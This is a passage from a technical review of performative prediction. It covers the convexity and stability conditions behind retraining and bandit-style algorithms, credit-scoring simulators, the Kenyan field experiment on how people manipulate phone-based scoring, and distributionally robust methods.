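Zhao calls this property weak convexity. (Elsewhere, "weak convexity" often means λ-convexity with a negative λ.) The proof follows the convexity proof of Miller and colleagues with θ′ fixed at θ_O, so the threshold has the same form. It also leaves an extra term of (c/2 − εβ)‖θ_O − θ‖², so below the threshold the performative risk satisfies weak strong convexity with constant c − 2εβ.

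The second theorem is the same claim for the restricted secant inequality, but its proof has a gap. When θ is within distance 1 of the optimum, Zhao's constant is c‖θ − θ_O‖ − (β + L_z)ε, which becomes negative as θ approaches θ_O. A different last step closes the gap if θ_O is in the interior of Θ. Both parts of the gradient are then zero at θ_O. Mixture dominance makes DPR convex in its first argument, and smoothness and sensitivity limit how fast the shift part changes with the model. Together, these give the inequality with constant c − 2εβ.

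Both theorems rely mainly on the assumption that the optimum is stable. In the interior of Θ, stability means that the shift part of the gradient is zero at the optimum, so a slight change in the data would not alter the optimal model's expected loss. In the biased coin example, the stable point μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum μ/(1 − 2ε) coincide only if μ or ε is zero. With exponential demand, the optimum is never stable, because a seller who takes current demand as fixed always wants a higher price. The theorems therefore do not cover the example at the start of this section.

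Zhao points out in a remark that the assumption holds in one natural class of problems. If the lowest achievable loss is the same on every induced distribution, any stable point attains that loss and must be optimal. This happens when the model can always predict the mean exactly and the noise does not change, as with the loss ½(z − θ)² and outcomes centred on εθ.

When the optimum is stable, however, a bank hardly needs the theorems. Let G(θ) be the refitted model. Under the restricted secant inequality on D(θ_O), the earlier contraction argument gives

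‖G(θ) − θ_O‖ ≤ (εβ/c)‖θ − θ_O‖.

Ordinary retraining then converges to the optimum for every ε below c/β, which is twice Zhao's threshold, and it does not require mixture dominance. The bank never has to estimate the shift part.

Zhao also bounds the risk of a stable point without assuming anything about curvature. If no deployment moves the data by more than a distance B, and the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of z, then the risk of every stable point is within L_zB of the minimum. For instance, if a bank's choice of model can change the outcomes of at most 2% of applicants, and changing one outcome alters the loss by at most 1, then the risk of any stable model is within 0.02 of the minimum.

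### Ruling out models without deploying them

If descent might end at a poor local minimum, the bank has to explore. The standard theory of exploration is that of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes only the reward of the option it picked. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, observe that a bank learns more than this. After deploying θ, it has data from D(θ), and it can compute the loss of any other model φ on those data. The only thing it does not know is how far the data would move if it deployed φ. Therefore

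DPR(θ, φ) − L_zε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(φ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) + L_zε‖θ − φ‖.

In the coin example with μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and θ between −1 and 1, L_z = 2. Deploying θ = 0 gives a risk of 0.25. On the resulting data, model φ has a loss of 0.25 − 0.2φ + φ², and the risk of deploying φ differs from this loss by at most L_zε|φ| = 0.5|φ|. When φ is above 0.7 or below −0.3, the lower bound on its risk exceeds 0.25, so one deployment rules out half of all models. The bank could not have ruled out any models if it had recorded only the risk of 0.25 and a limit on how fast the risk can change.

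The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues proceeds in phases. It starts with all models active and an error tolerance of 1, which it halves after each phase. In each phase, the bank

1. chooses a grid of models such that every active model is close to one of them, at a distance of at most the tolerance divided by L_zε;
2. deploys a grid model long enough to estimate every model's loss on its data to within the tolerance;
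3. computes a lower bound on the risk of each active model, and the smallest upper bound over all models;
4. discards the models whose lower bounds exceed the smallest upper bound by more than twice the tolerance;
5. moves on to the next grid model that still has an active model nearby.

None of these steps uses convexity, or even continuity of the loss in θ. In the earlier example, the bank offers help when its forecast default rate exceeds 15%, and its risk has a local minimum of 0.09 at a forecast of 10% and a slightly lower one at 20%. With L_zε = 0.4, the data from the 10% forecast show only that the risk at 20% is between 0.06 and 0.14. The algorithm therefore cannot discard 20% and keeps exploring that region.

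Performative regret adds up, over T deployments, how much each deployed model's risk exceeds the minimum. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, Jagadeesan and colleagues bound it by

√T + T^((k+1)/(k+2)) (L_zε)^(k/(k+2)).

Here k is the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the near-optimal models grows as the balls shrink. It is at most the number of parameters d. If ε = 0, one model's data can be used to estimate every model's risk, so only the √T term remains, which comes from sampling error. The bound for an ordinary bandit algorithm has L_θ + L_zε in place of L_zε, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with θ, so it still includes a term for exploration when the data do not react to the model.

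In high dimensions, the algorithm can need an impractical number of deployments. To get within Δ of the lowest possible risk, it needs about (L_zε/Δ)^k/Δ² of them. In the worst case, k equals the number of parameters, so with 20 parameters, L_zε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the algorithm needs about 10²⁴ deployments. Derivative-free descent on a convex risk needs about 4 million samples. If the risk rises quadratically around a single optimum, k is about half the number of parameters, and the number of deployments falls to about 10¹⁴. The algorithm also requires L_zε in advance, and ε is generally unknown. If the bank underestimates ε, the bounds are too narrow and may exclude the optimum.

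Knowing the form of the shift avoids the exponential dependence on dimension. For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues keep a set of plausible values for the shift matrix M and always deploy the model with the lowest risk under the most favourable of them. The regret then grows at most like √T times the larger of d and √(dm), where m is the number of variables in a data point. This method does not require convexity, unlike the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues. But the theorem bounds only the regret over deployments, not the computation needed to choose each model, which can mean minimising a non-convex function.

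*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) shows that assuming a form for the shift can help even if that form is wrong. A bank using this method deploys random models, fits a simple model of the response and minimises the predicted risk. The excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors: the largest gap between predicted and true risk that would remain with unlimited data, and a sampling error that typically shrinks like 1/√n.

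One of their examples is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The bank wrongly assumes the probability is 0.5 + bθ. When forecasts are drawn uniformly, its estimate of b approaches μ + 0.75η. For μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the true risk is concave above θ = 0.61 and lowest at θ = 1, where it is 0.100. The bank's estimate approaches b = 0.325, so it picks θ = 0.964, where the true risk is 0.117. The theorem bounds the excess risk at 0.15, far above the actual 0.017.

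### Searching over distributions instead of models

A risk that is not convex in the parameters can be convex in the distribution they induce. With exponential demand, let q = a·exp(−bθ) be the mean demand. The price that produces q is θ = ln(a/q)/b, so the negative of revenue is

(q/b) ln(q/a).

The second derivative of the risk with respect to q is 1/(bq), which is positive at every q, so the risk is convex in q. The change of variable also removes the flat stretch at high prices. At a price of 20, with a = 100 and b = 0.5, the slope of the risk is 0.04 per unit of price but −18 per unit of demand.

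*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) builds a two-level algorithm on this idea for a seller who does not know how prices affect demand. The outer level runs derivative-free descent on the parameters of the distribution, comparing the risks of two target distributions at each step. The seller can set only the price, not the demand, so for each target the inner level tries different models (here, prices) until one produces data that match the target distribution.

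The guarantee assumes that the risk is convex in the parameters of the distribution and changes with them at a bounded rate. It also assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the inner search minimises, is convex in θ. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Whether the divergence is convex in the price θ depends on the noise as well as on mean demand q. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, the divergence from a target mean q* is q*·ln(q*/q) + q − q*. With q = a·exp(−bθ), this is a linear function of the price plus a·exp(−bθ), so it is convex. If sales are normal with a fixed variance, the divergence is proportional to (q* − q)², which is not convex in the price once mean demand is below half the target.

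The examples in the paper are less convincing. In one, mean demand q is √θ, so the negative of revenue is −q³. This is concave in q, although Chen and colleagues state that it is convex. In another, the probability of a positive outcome is θ², and the risk is convex in that probability only because the loss is the negative of squared error, which rewards inaccurate predictions.

The proof also requires all models that induce the same distribution to have the same risk, because the inner search accepts any model that induces the target distribution. The paper does not list this condition, and it fails in the credit-scoring simulator. Applicants can change only three of the ten features, so the coefficients on the other seven do not affect the data, and matching a target distribution does not determine them. The bank would have to choose those coefficients by ordinary training on the matched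 data.

Under its assumptions, the method has a regret of about (d + k)N^(5/6) after N samples, where k is now the number of parameters of the distribution. This does not include what estimating the divergence would add. The regret grows polynomially rather than exponentially with dimension, but the average excess risk falls only as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. With d = k = 20, reaching an excess of 0.01 would take about 4 × 10²¹ samples, up to constants.

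### Which valley the bank ends up in

When the performative risk has several local minima, the starting point can determine which one a training process ends at or near. The region of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points that lead to it in this way. Dong and Ratliff study these regions in *Which Echo Chamber?* for repeated gradient descent, which computes the gradient as if the data distribution were fixed and so omits the part due to the distribution's response to the model. They treat the method as gradient descent on the performative risk, with the omitted part as a disturbance.

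A variant of an earlier example shows how the disturbance can redraw these regions. Every outcome is 1, the model predicts θx, and the loss is ½(1 − θx)². People's features respond to the coefficient, so that x is 2θ + 0.1 plus or minus 1 with equal probability. The performative risk,

½(1 − 2θ² − 0.1θ)² + ½θ²,

has two valleys with a ridge between them at about −0.03. Repeated gradient descent has its own dividing line at about −0.10.

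| Starting point | Descent on the performative risk | Repeated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Above −0.03 | 0.59, risk 0.204 | 0.50, risk 0.227 |
| Between −0.10 and −0.03 | −0.63, risk 0.235 | 0.50, risk 0.227 |
| Below −0.10 | −0.63, risk 0.235 | −0.50, risk 0.278 |

Repeated gradient descent never reaches the bottom of either valley. But when it starts between the two lines, it ends at a better model than true descent does, because the disturbance carries it over the ridge.

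Dong and Ratliff prove that such a process stays near a local minimum if the disturbance is weak enough. Suppose the valley around the minimum has the same curvature λ in all directions, and the shift part has length at most δ + ηr at distance r from the minimum, with η below λ. If the bank starts inside the valley and δ is small enough, it approaches the minimum exponentially fast until it is about δ/(λ − η) away. The coin with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25 has λ = 1, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, so this distance is 0.2. The stable point is actually 0.067 from the optimum.

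Repeated gradient descent can settle exactly at the minimum only if δ = 0, which requires the minimum to be stable. Their second theorem implicitly requires this too. It replaces the limit on the size of the shift part with a condition on its direction, called performative alignment, under which the shift part never points uphill on the performative risk. This condition is sufficient for convergence but stricter than necessary, since it excludes cases where the model part and the shift part point the same way and stepping against either one lowers the risk.

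Their main illustration is a simulated company that hires from two groups with equal productivity. If group 1 makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply in the next round. If it makes up more, its share of applicants grows, up to half. The company updates a linear classifier from each round's data. In one run the initial classifier favoured group 1, and in another it disfavoured the group. After 300 rounds, both classifiers had nearly stopped using group membership, but in the second run group 1 had almost disappeared from the applicant pool. A check of the final classifier alone would not reveal the difference. (The applicant pool here depends on the previous pool, so Dong and Ratliff have to count its composition among the model's parameters to fit the theory.)

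### Gradient dominance in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy, as when a recommender system changes how its users behave. It gives an example in which a stable policy earns less than the optimal one, but it looks for stable policies.

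Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm that provably finds the optimal policy in polynomial time. They add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy regulariser, with weight τ. The resulting value is not concave in the policy, which is the counterpart of a non-convex risk. But it satisfies a gradient dominance inequality: for any two policies π₀ and π₁,

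V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + (1/ω) max_π ∇V(π₀)·(π − π₀) − (c/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

Here V(π) is the value of π in the environment that results from deploying it, and ω is a lower bound on the share of discounted time spent in each state. If no small change improves π₀, the middle term is zero. If c is also nonnegative, π₀ is optimal, and if c is positive, it is the only optimum.

The algorithm estimates the gradient from pairs of slightly altered policies and moves part of the way towards the policy that is best according to that estimate. It needs about 1/Δ⁴ policy evaluations to get within Δ of the optimum. In a simulation, it outperformed repeated retraining, whether or not the value included the bonus.

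Making c non-negative is difficult because c falls as the environment becomes more sensitive to the policy, so the bonus must be large enough to offset the shift. But a larger bonus also pulls the optimum towards random behaviour. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reaching an optimal policy requires conditions of this kind. It instead pursues local stability, which it guarantees without those conditions, even when several agents learn at once.

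In Chen and Huang's theorem, a larger bonus raises c only if the environment is not too sensitive to the policy, because τ also multiplies one of the terms that lower c. With two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, c can be non-negative only if the transition probabilities change by less than about 0.00024 per unit change in the policy, however large τ is.

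## How far the assumptions hold in practice

The convexity results rest on assumptions about the loss and about how people respond. A bank chooses its own loss, so it can check most of the assumptions about the loss by calculation. Only a few experiments provide evidence about the assumptions on how people respond. In some cases the evidence shows that an assumption is false, and in others there is little evidence either way.

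### Strong convexity and the credit simulator

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameter vector but not the network's predictions. A strongly convex function has only one minimiser, so the loss could be strongly convex only if all the hidden units in the best network were identical.

In logistic regression, the curvature of one applicant's loss is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the predicted probability of default. At a score of 10 or −10, this factor is below 0.00005. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty to guarantee a useful γ. With β = 2, the value Perdomo and colleagues use as a minimum, the penalties in the two main studies of the credit-scoring simulator imply very small thresholds for convexity.

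| Study | Penalty γ | Threshold γ/(2β) | Values of ε tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.01 and 80, among others |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 and 100 |

Miller and colleagues limit the coefficient vector to length 10, so at ε = 0.0005 no applicant moves by more than 0.005 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of open credit lines were five accounts, the largest possible move would be a fortieth of an account.

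The true threshold is probably lower still, because β = 2 is too small. Perdomo and colleagues derive it from the fact that y is 0 or 1, but the gradient of the loss is (h − y)x plus a penalty term, and h also changes with x. For an applicant whose feature vector has length 4 and is at right angles to a coefficient vector of length 10 on the features that applicants can change, β is about 10. This lowers the threshold to 0.0001, the smaller of the two values Miller and colleagues tested.

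The risk is convex at that value anyway. By the direct calculation for the simulator, the shift removes at most 0.9ε of curvature in Miller and colleagues' version, so a penalty of 0.002 guarantees convexity up to ε ≈ 0.0022.

The same calculation shows that the risk is not convex for the large values of ε. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, the model with all coefficients at zero predicts 50% for everyone. About 45% of people in the data default, so at this model the curvature along a feature that applicants can change is about 0.25 + 0.054 − 0.1ε. This is negative for every ε above about 3, and at ε = 80 it is −7.7. In Miller and colleagues' version, features move the other way, but the curvature is about −36 at ε = 100 for a model with an intercept of −1 and all other coefficients at zero.

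The bank could restore convexity with a larger penalty, but this would also shrink the fitted coefficient. In the version of Perdomo and colleagues, ε = 1 would require a penalty of about 1.1. With one feature of variance 1, the slope of the logistic loss at θ = 0 is at most ½, and this penalty makes the slope change by at least 1.1 per unit of θ. The fitted coefficient would therefore stay below 0.46 even without feedback, however well the feature predicts default.

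### Decisions made by cut-off

Many institutions act on a prediction only when it passes a cut-off, which Farina and Perdomo treat as a common source of discontinuous distribution maps. However, the jump in their Wisconsin example is evidence about individual students. A slight change to the school's model moves only a few students across the cut-off, so the distribution of all students' data need not jump.

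To see what remains of convexity, suppose a school forecasts each student's probability of dropping out as θ + s, where s is a fixed score that differs between students. Students with forecasts above 30% get help, which lowers their probability of dropping out by 20 percentage points. Let p be the density of s, and let the loss be squared error. The curvature of the performative risk is then

2 + 0.4p(0.3 − θ) + 0.08p′(0.3 − θ).

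The last term can be negative, since p′ is the slope of the density. If s has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature never falls below 0.9 and the risk is strongly convex. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the curvature falls to about −3.9 near θ = 0.24, so the risk is not convex. The jump in each student's outcome is the same in both cases, but the number of students with similar forecasts differs. A school can find this number in its own records.

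The general threshold theorem would not have established convexity in the first case, because the sensitivity is about 0.8, which exceeds the threshold of ½. Mixture dominance also fails, because the data term is negative for some models.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examine the usual assumption that every applicant knows the rule and changes their features in perfect response to it. Under this assumption, everyone below the cut-off who finds it worthwhile to reach it moves exactly to it, which leaves a gap just below the cut-off and a crowd at it. They argue that real data often show no such discontinuity.

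They also prove that no stable point exists if any positive fraction of people does not behave this way. In lending, for example, suppose that applicants with higher natural scores are more likely to repay, and that a few applicants never change their scores. The crowd who raise their scores to the cut-off have lower natural scores, on average, than the unchanged applicants just below it, so they repay less often. If the crowd is worth lending to, so are those unchanged applicants, and the bank should lower the cut-off. If not, the bank should raise the cut-off slightly to exclude the crowd. Without the unchanged applicants, nobody would score just below the cut-off, and the bank would see no reason in its data to lower it.

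This does not contradict the existence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, because the bank here minimises the number of wrong decisions, and that loss jumps at the cut-off. The applicants' response has a finite sensitivity. Suppose the density of scores is p and applicants can raise their scores by at most r. If the bank raises the cut-off by a small amount δ, a share pr of applicants moves up by δ, and a share pδ gives up and falls back by r. The total movement is 2prδ, so the sensitivity is 2pr. With p = 1.5 and r = 0.1, it is 0.3.

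Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt propose a noisy response as an alternative. Each person perceives the rule with a random error and responds to the perceived rule, so people spread out around the cut-off. This makes the aggregate response smooth, which helps ensure that stable points exist. They also show that the optimal rule under noisy responses burdens applicants less than the optimal rule under perfect responses.

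A smooth response does not by itself make the performative risk convex. In the earlier example where the outcome switches from 1 to 0 as the forecast θ rises past ½, suppose that people perceive the forecast with a normal error of standard deviation σ. The sensitivity then falls from infinity to about 0.4/σ, and θ = ½ becomes a stable point. But the performative risk, which was convex without the noise, is convex with it only if σ is at least 0.108. At σ = 0.05, its curvature at θ = 0.6 is about −2.3. Descent would still reach the minimum, because ½ remains the only stationary point.

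### Linear responses and the Kenyan field experiment

In the simulator, shifts are linear because benefits are linear and costs are quadratic. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested these assumptions in a field experiment in Kenya with real money at stake. They used the same model of behaviour to train decision rules, and then deployed them.

They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to the data, imitating the apps that offer small loans in Kenya on the basis of phone use. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives the number of participants as 1,557. They were adults who owned smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week the app assigned every participant one of three kinds of task:

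- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour.
- In simple challenges, the app rewarded or penalised a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent after 6pm.
- In complex challenges, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant had some characteristic, such as a high income.

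The simple challenges measured how much each behaviour responds to payment. The complex challenges compared a standard linear rule, trained on control weeks as if behaviour were fixed, with a robust rule that accounted for the response to payment. Only some participants saw the formula that set their payment. The table shows the typical error in the payments, pooled over all the characteristics the app predicted.

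| Decision rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule. This is good evidence that planning for people's responses can reduce error outside a simulator, though rules based on many nonlinear response models might also have done better than the standard rule.

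Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) test linearity more directly in their appendix. They took 179,475 observations, each recording one behaviour of one participant in one week, and subtracted that person's usual behaviour and the average for the week. They plotted the change in behaviour against the size of the incentive. The response was roughly linear, and they call quadratic costs "a reasonable (if imperfect) approximation in our setting."

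The test has several limits. It pools many behaviours, so bends in opposite directions could cancel out. Many of the observations come from control weeks, when the incentive was zero. The app paid per action up to a cap, so the test provides little evidence about what people do when a decision depends on a cut-off. The researchers also never gave participants the secret version for a characteristic after showing them its formula. That was sensible for comparing the two versions, but the experiment therefore does not test the theory's assumption that the response depends only on the current model.

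The plot also suggests a nonlinear response, as participants seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Few participants faced penalties, so the evidence is weak, but if the difference is real, mixture dominance can fail. Suppose a coefficient of 1 raises a behaviour by 1 unit, but a coefficient of −1 lowers it by only 0.5. The average of the two models has a coefficient of 0 and causes no change, whereas an equal mixture of their data has a mean change of 0.25. For any loss that falls linearly as the behaviour rises, the mixture has the lower expected loss, which violates mixture dominance.

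### Differences between people

In the experiment, some behaviours and some people were much easier to change than others. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that changing the number of calls one makes costs about 14 times as much as changing the number of texts one sends, so the same payment per action changes the number of texts about 14 times as much. Participants who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour, but most of the variation between people was unexplained.

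Such differences are compatible with mixture dominance, because the coupling argument for location-scale families requires each data point to move linearly with θ but allows different points to move at different speeds. The differences do affect the two-stage method, which estimates one common shift matrix M. It would predict the average response correctly but miss the extra spread.

For a linear rule with squared error, one can work out what the Kenyan response model implies for the performative risk. Let the rule pay k + θx, where the natural behaviour x₀ has mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal payment y has mean 0 and its covariance with x₀ is b. A person with ease of manipulation g changes x₀ to x₀ + gθ, where g has mean 1, variance v and no relation to x₀ or y. The reaction raises the person's payment by gθ². If a = k + θ² is the average payment, the performative risk is, apart from a constant,

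a² + (b − θ)² + vθ⁴.

This risk is convex in a and θ, however much people differ. It is not convex in the original parameters k and θ, since its curvature is negative in some direction at k = −1 and θ = 0. But changing between k and a is smooth and reversible, so the risk has only one stationary point in either set of parameters. If everyone finds manipulation equally easy, so that v = 0, the best coefficient is b, the same as without manipulation, and the intercept offsets the shift. With b = 1 and v = 1, the best coefficient falls to about 0.59.

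The conclusion depends on g being unrelated to the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that manipulation can improve predictions when the two are correlated, because the people who change their behaviour thereby reveal something about themselves. This can also create several optima. Suppose that half of all people cannot change x at all and the other half move it by 2θ, and that the rule is trying to identify the second group, so y = g − 1. The natural behaviour is uninformative, with b = 0. After choosing the best intercept, the bank faces the risk

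(1 − θ²)² + θ²,

which is 1 at θ = 0 and has two minima of 0.75, at about 0.71 and −0.71. Rewarding the behaviour and penalising it work equally well, because the second group earns more by reacting in either case. The response is linear for every person, yet the risk is not convex.

### Measuring the size of a response or its shape

Several studies have measured how strongly people or outcomes respond to an algorithm or a rule. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used a browser extension to randomly rearrange online search results, and estimated the causal effect of each arrangement from tens of thousands of clicks. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) list cases from other studies. After a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. After local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility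 formula for social programmes, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

These studies are good evidence that feedback exists and can be large. But each compares only two arrangements or rules, which gives the size of the response between them but not its shape. A straight line, a curve and a jump could all fit the same two points. Finding the shape requires deploying at least three models whose parameters lie along a line, as the Kenyan experiment did by varying the payment for each behaviour.

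Three deployments are also enough to look for violations of mixture dominance. In the earlier example, where the bank helps borrowers whose forecast default rate exceeds 15%, the default rate at a forecast of 15% is one percentage point above the average of the rates at 10% and 20%. With about 5,000 borrowers under each forecast, that gap would be roughly two standard errors. A test like this can refute mixture dominance, but passing it would not show that the condition holds for every pair of models.

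A more basic problem is telling feedback apart from other changes in the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detection method based on controlled experiments. The method divides a feature's range into groups, predicts one class for each group regardless of the true outcome, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases become more common wherever the method predicts a particular class, the predictions are probably attracting them. In simulations without feedback, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs.

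The method can detect feedback but not identify its form. To test it, Gower-Winter and colleagues wrote a data generator and added simulated feedback to three datasets, because they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected feedback from predictions.

### Benchmarks that assume the response

Most experiments in this field share the limitation that they start from real records and then shift the data by a formula. Lee and Zrnic did this in 2026 with 17 credit features. Mofakhami and colleagues adapted the code of the original credit-scoring simulator. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) starts from the *Give Me Some Credit* data and simulates applicants who maximise their own benefit. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) also applies a simulated shift to credit records, and finds that correcting for this shift works better than ordinary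 training as the shift gets stronger.

Such simulator tests can show whether an algorithm works when the response has the assumed linear form, how many samples it needs and how sensitive it is to tuning. Success in these tests is not evidence that real borrowers respond linearly. The records cannot show this either, because they contain no experiment in which the lender varied its model.

The simulator assumes that changing a feature never changes whether a person defaults. This is plausible if applicants only make their records look better, but it would be wrong if, for example, paying down a credit card made a borrower safer. The simulated data cannot distinguish the two cases.

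### When the model of the response is wrong

The best argument for simple response models is that they can be useful even when they are wrong. Lin and Zrnic's bound is twice the sum of a sampling error and the response model's largest error in predicting the risk, and it holds even if the true performative risk is not convex. The computation depends on the shape of the predicted risk, and the bank can choose a response model that makes the predicted risk convex.

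The bank that helps borrowers above 15% is an example. Its true risk has a poor local minimum at a forecast of 10% and its global minimum at 20%. Suppose the bank wrongly assumes that the default rate is linear in the forecast. It tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 40% and, with enough data, fits a default rate of about 0.123 − 0.273θ. The predicted risk is strongly convex and lowest at a forecast of 16.8%. The true risk there is 0.0898, which is only 0.0018 above the minimum. The theorem's upper bound on this excess is 0.047.

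The wrong model also lets the bank escape the poor local minimum. A forecast of 16.8% is past the point where help begins, so the bank can reach 20% by trying nearby forecasts and moving in the direction that lowers risk. This works because the bank tried forecasts across the whole range before fitting the line.

Lin and Zrnic also express the bound in terms of the share p of people who deviate from the model. If these people behave arbitrarily, everyone else follows the model, and the loss never exceeds B in absolute value, then the excess risk is at most 4Bp with unlimited data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and p = 5%, the bound is 0.2, which a slightly sharper argument halves to 0.1 because the loss is never negative. That is still large under squared error, where predicting 50% for everyone has a risk of only 0.25. When few people deviate, the bound therefore rules out a very large excess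 risk, but it does not show that the chosen model is close to optimal.

In another of the paper's examples, a bank models how two features shift but misses that a third shifts too. Suppose the third feature moves by 0.1 for each unit of its coefficient, the coefficient is at most 1, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of the data. The excess risk from the mistake is then at most 0.2.

The Kenyan experiment offers some evidence that cost estimates need not be precise. Björkegren and colleagues asked people hypothetical questions about how much they would change their behaviour for money, and used the answers instead of the experimental estimates to design robust rules. Some of the survey estimates were badly wrong, and the one for the cost of outgoing texts was about 100 times the experimental estimate. Yet for predicting income with a disclosed formula, the rule based on the survey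 achieved about 80% of the improvement over the standard rule that the rule based on the experiment did. For predicting intelligence, it achieved none of the improvement, but the rule based on the experiment barely improved on the standard rule either.

These figures are forecasts from the fitted model of behaviour, not results from deploying the survey-based rules. However, they are consistent with another finding from the appendix. The fitted model ranked disclosed rules by their actual error quite well, but sometimes predicted far more manipulation of the standard rules than occurred. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate, rather than by predicting exactly how much people will manipulate them.

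### Preparing for a range of responses

A bank can choose the parameters with the lowest worst-case risk over many response models instead of trusting one. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts from a nominal distribution map D, the bank's best guess at the true map. The robust risk of θ is the highest expected loss over all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from D(θ) is at most some radius ρ. If the true distribution at θ is within this radius, the true performative risk of θ is no higher than its robust risk.

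One of their examples shows the effect. The loss is θz, with θ between −1 and 1, and the nominal data are normal with mean a₁θ + a₀ and standard deviation σ. The robust risk is

a₁θ² + a₀θ + σ√(2ρ)|θ|.

The last term is a penalty that pulls θ towards zero. With a₁ = a₀ = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the ordinary optimum is θ = −0.5 and the robust one is θ = −0.4. The robust choice raises the risk from −0.25 to −0.24 if the nominal map is exactly right, but lowers it from −0.15 to −0.16 in the worst case within the radius.

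Xue and Sun also compare bounds on the excess risk. For the ordinary optimum, the bound depends on the largest error of the nominal map over all models in Θ. For the robust optimum, it depends mainly on ρ and on how much the loss varies under the truly optimal model. Large errors in the nominal map for models nobody would choose therefore raise the second bound less. As Xue and Sun note, these are only upper bounds, so the comparison suggests an advantage for the robust optimum but doesn't prove it.

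To compute the robust risk, they rewrite it as the minimum over μ ≥ 0 of

μ log E[exp(ℓ(Z; θ)/μ)] + μρ, where Z has distribution D(θ).

The algorithm alternates between improving θ and improving μ. Each update of θ is itself a performative problem, with exp(ℓ/μ) as the loss, so the algorithm needs convexity to guarantee a global minimum. If each person's loss is a convex function of θ after that person has reacted, the nominal risk and the robust risk are both convex. This covers the logistic classifier when only one class reacts and makes itself harder to recognise. It does not cover the biased coin, where the average loss can be convex but individual outcomes flip between 0 and 1.

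The bank still has to choose the radius ρ. Xue and Sun suggest basing it on a list of plausible response maps or on a small additional dataset. A larger radius protects against larger errors but makes the model more conservative.

Increasing the radius cannot cover every error, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the χ² divergence, is infinite when the true response puts data where the nominal map puts none. This would happen if real applicants moved slightly further than the formula in the credit-scoring simulator predicts. To cover this error, the bank would first have to spread out its nominal distribution, for example by adding noise to the predicted features.
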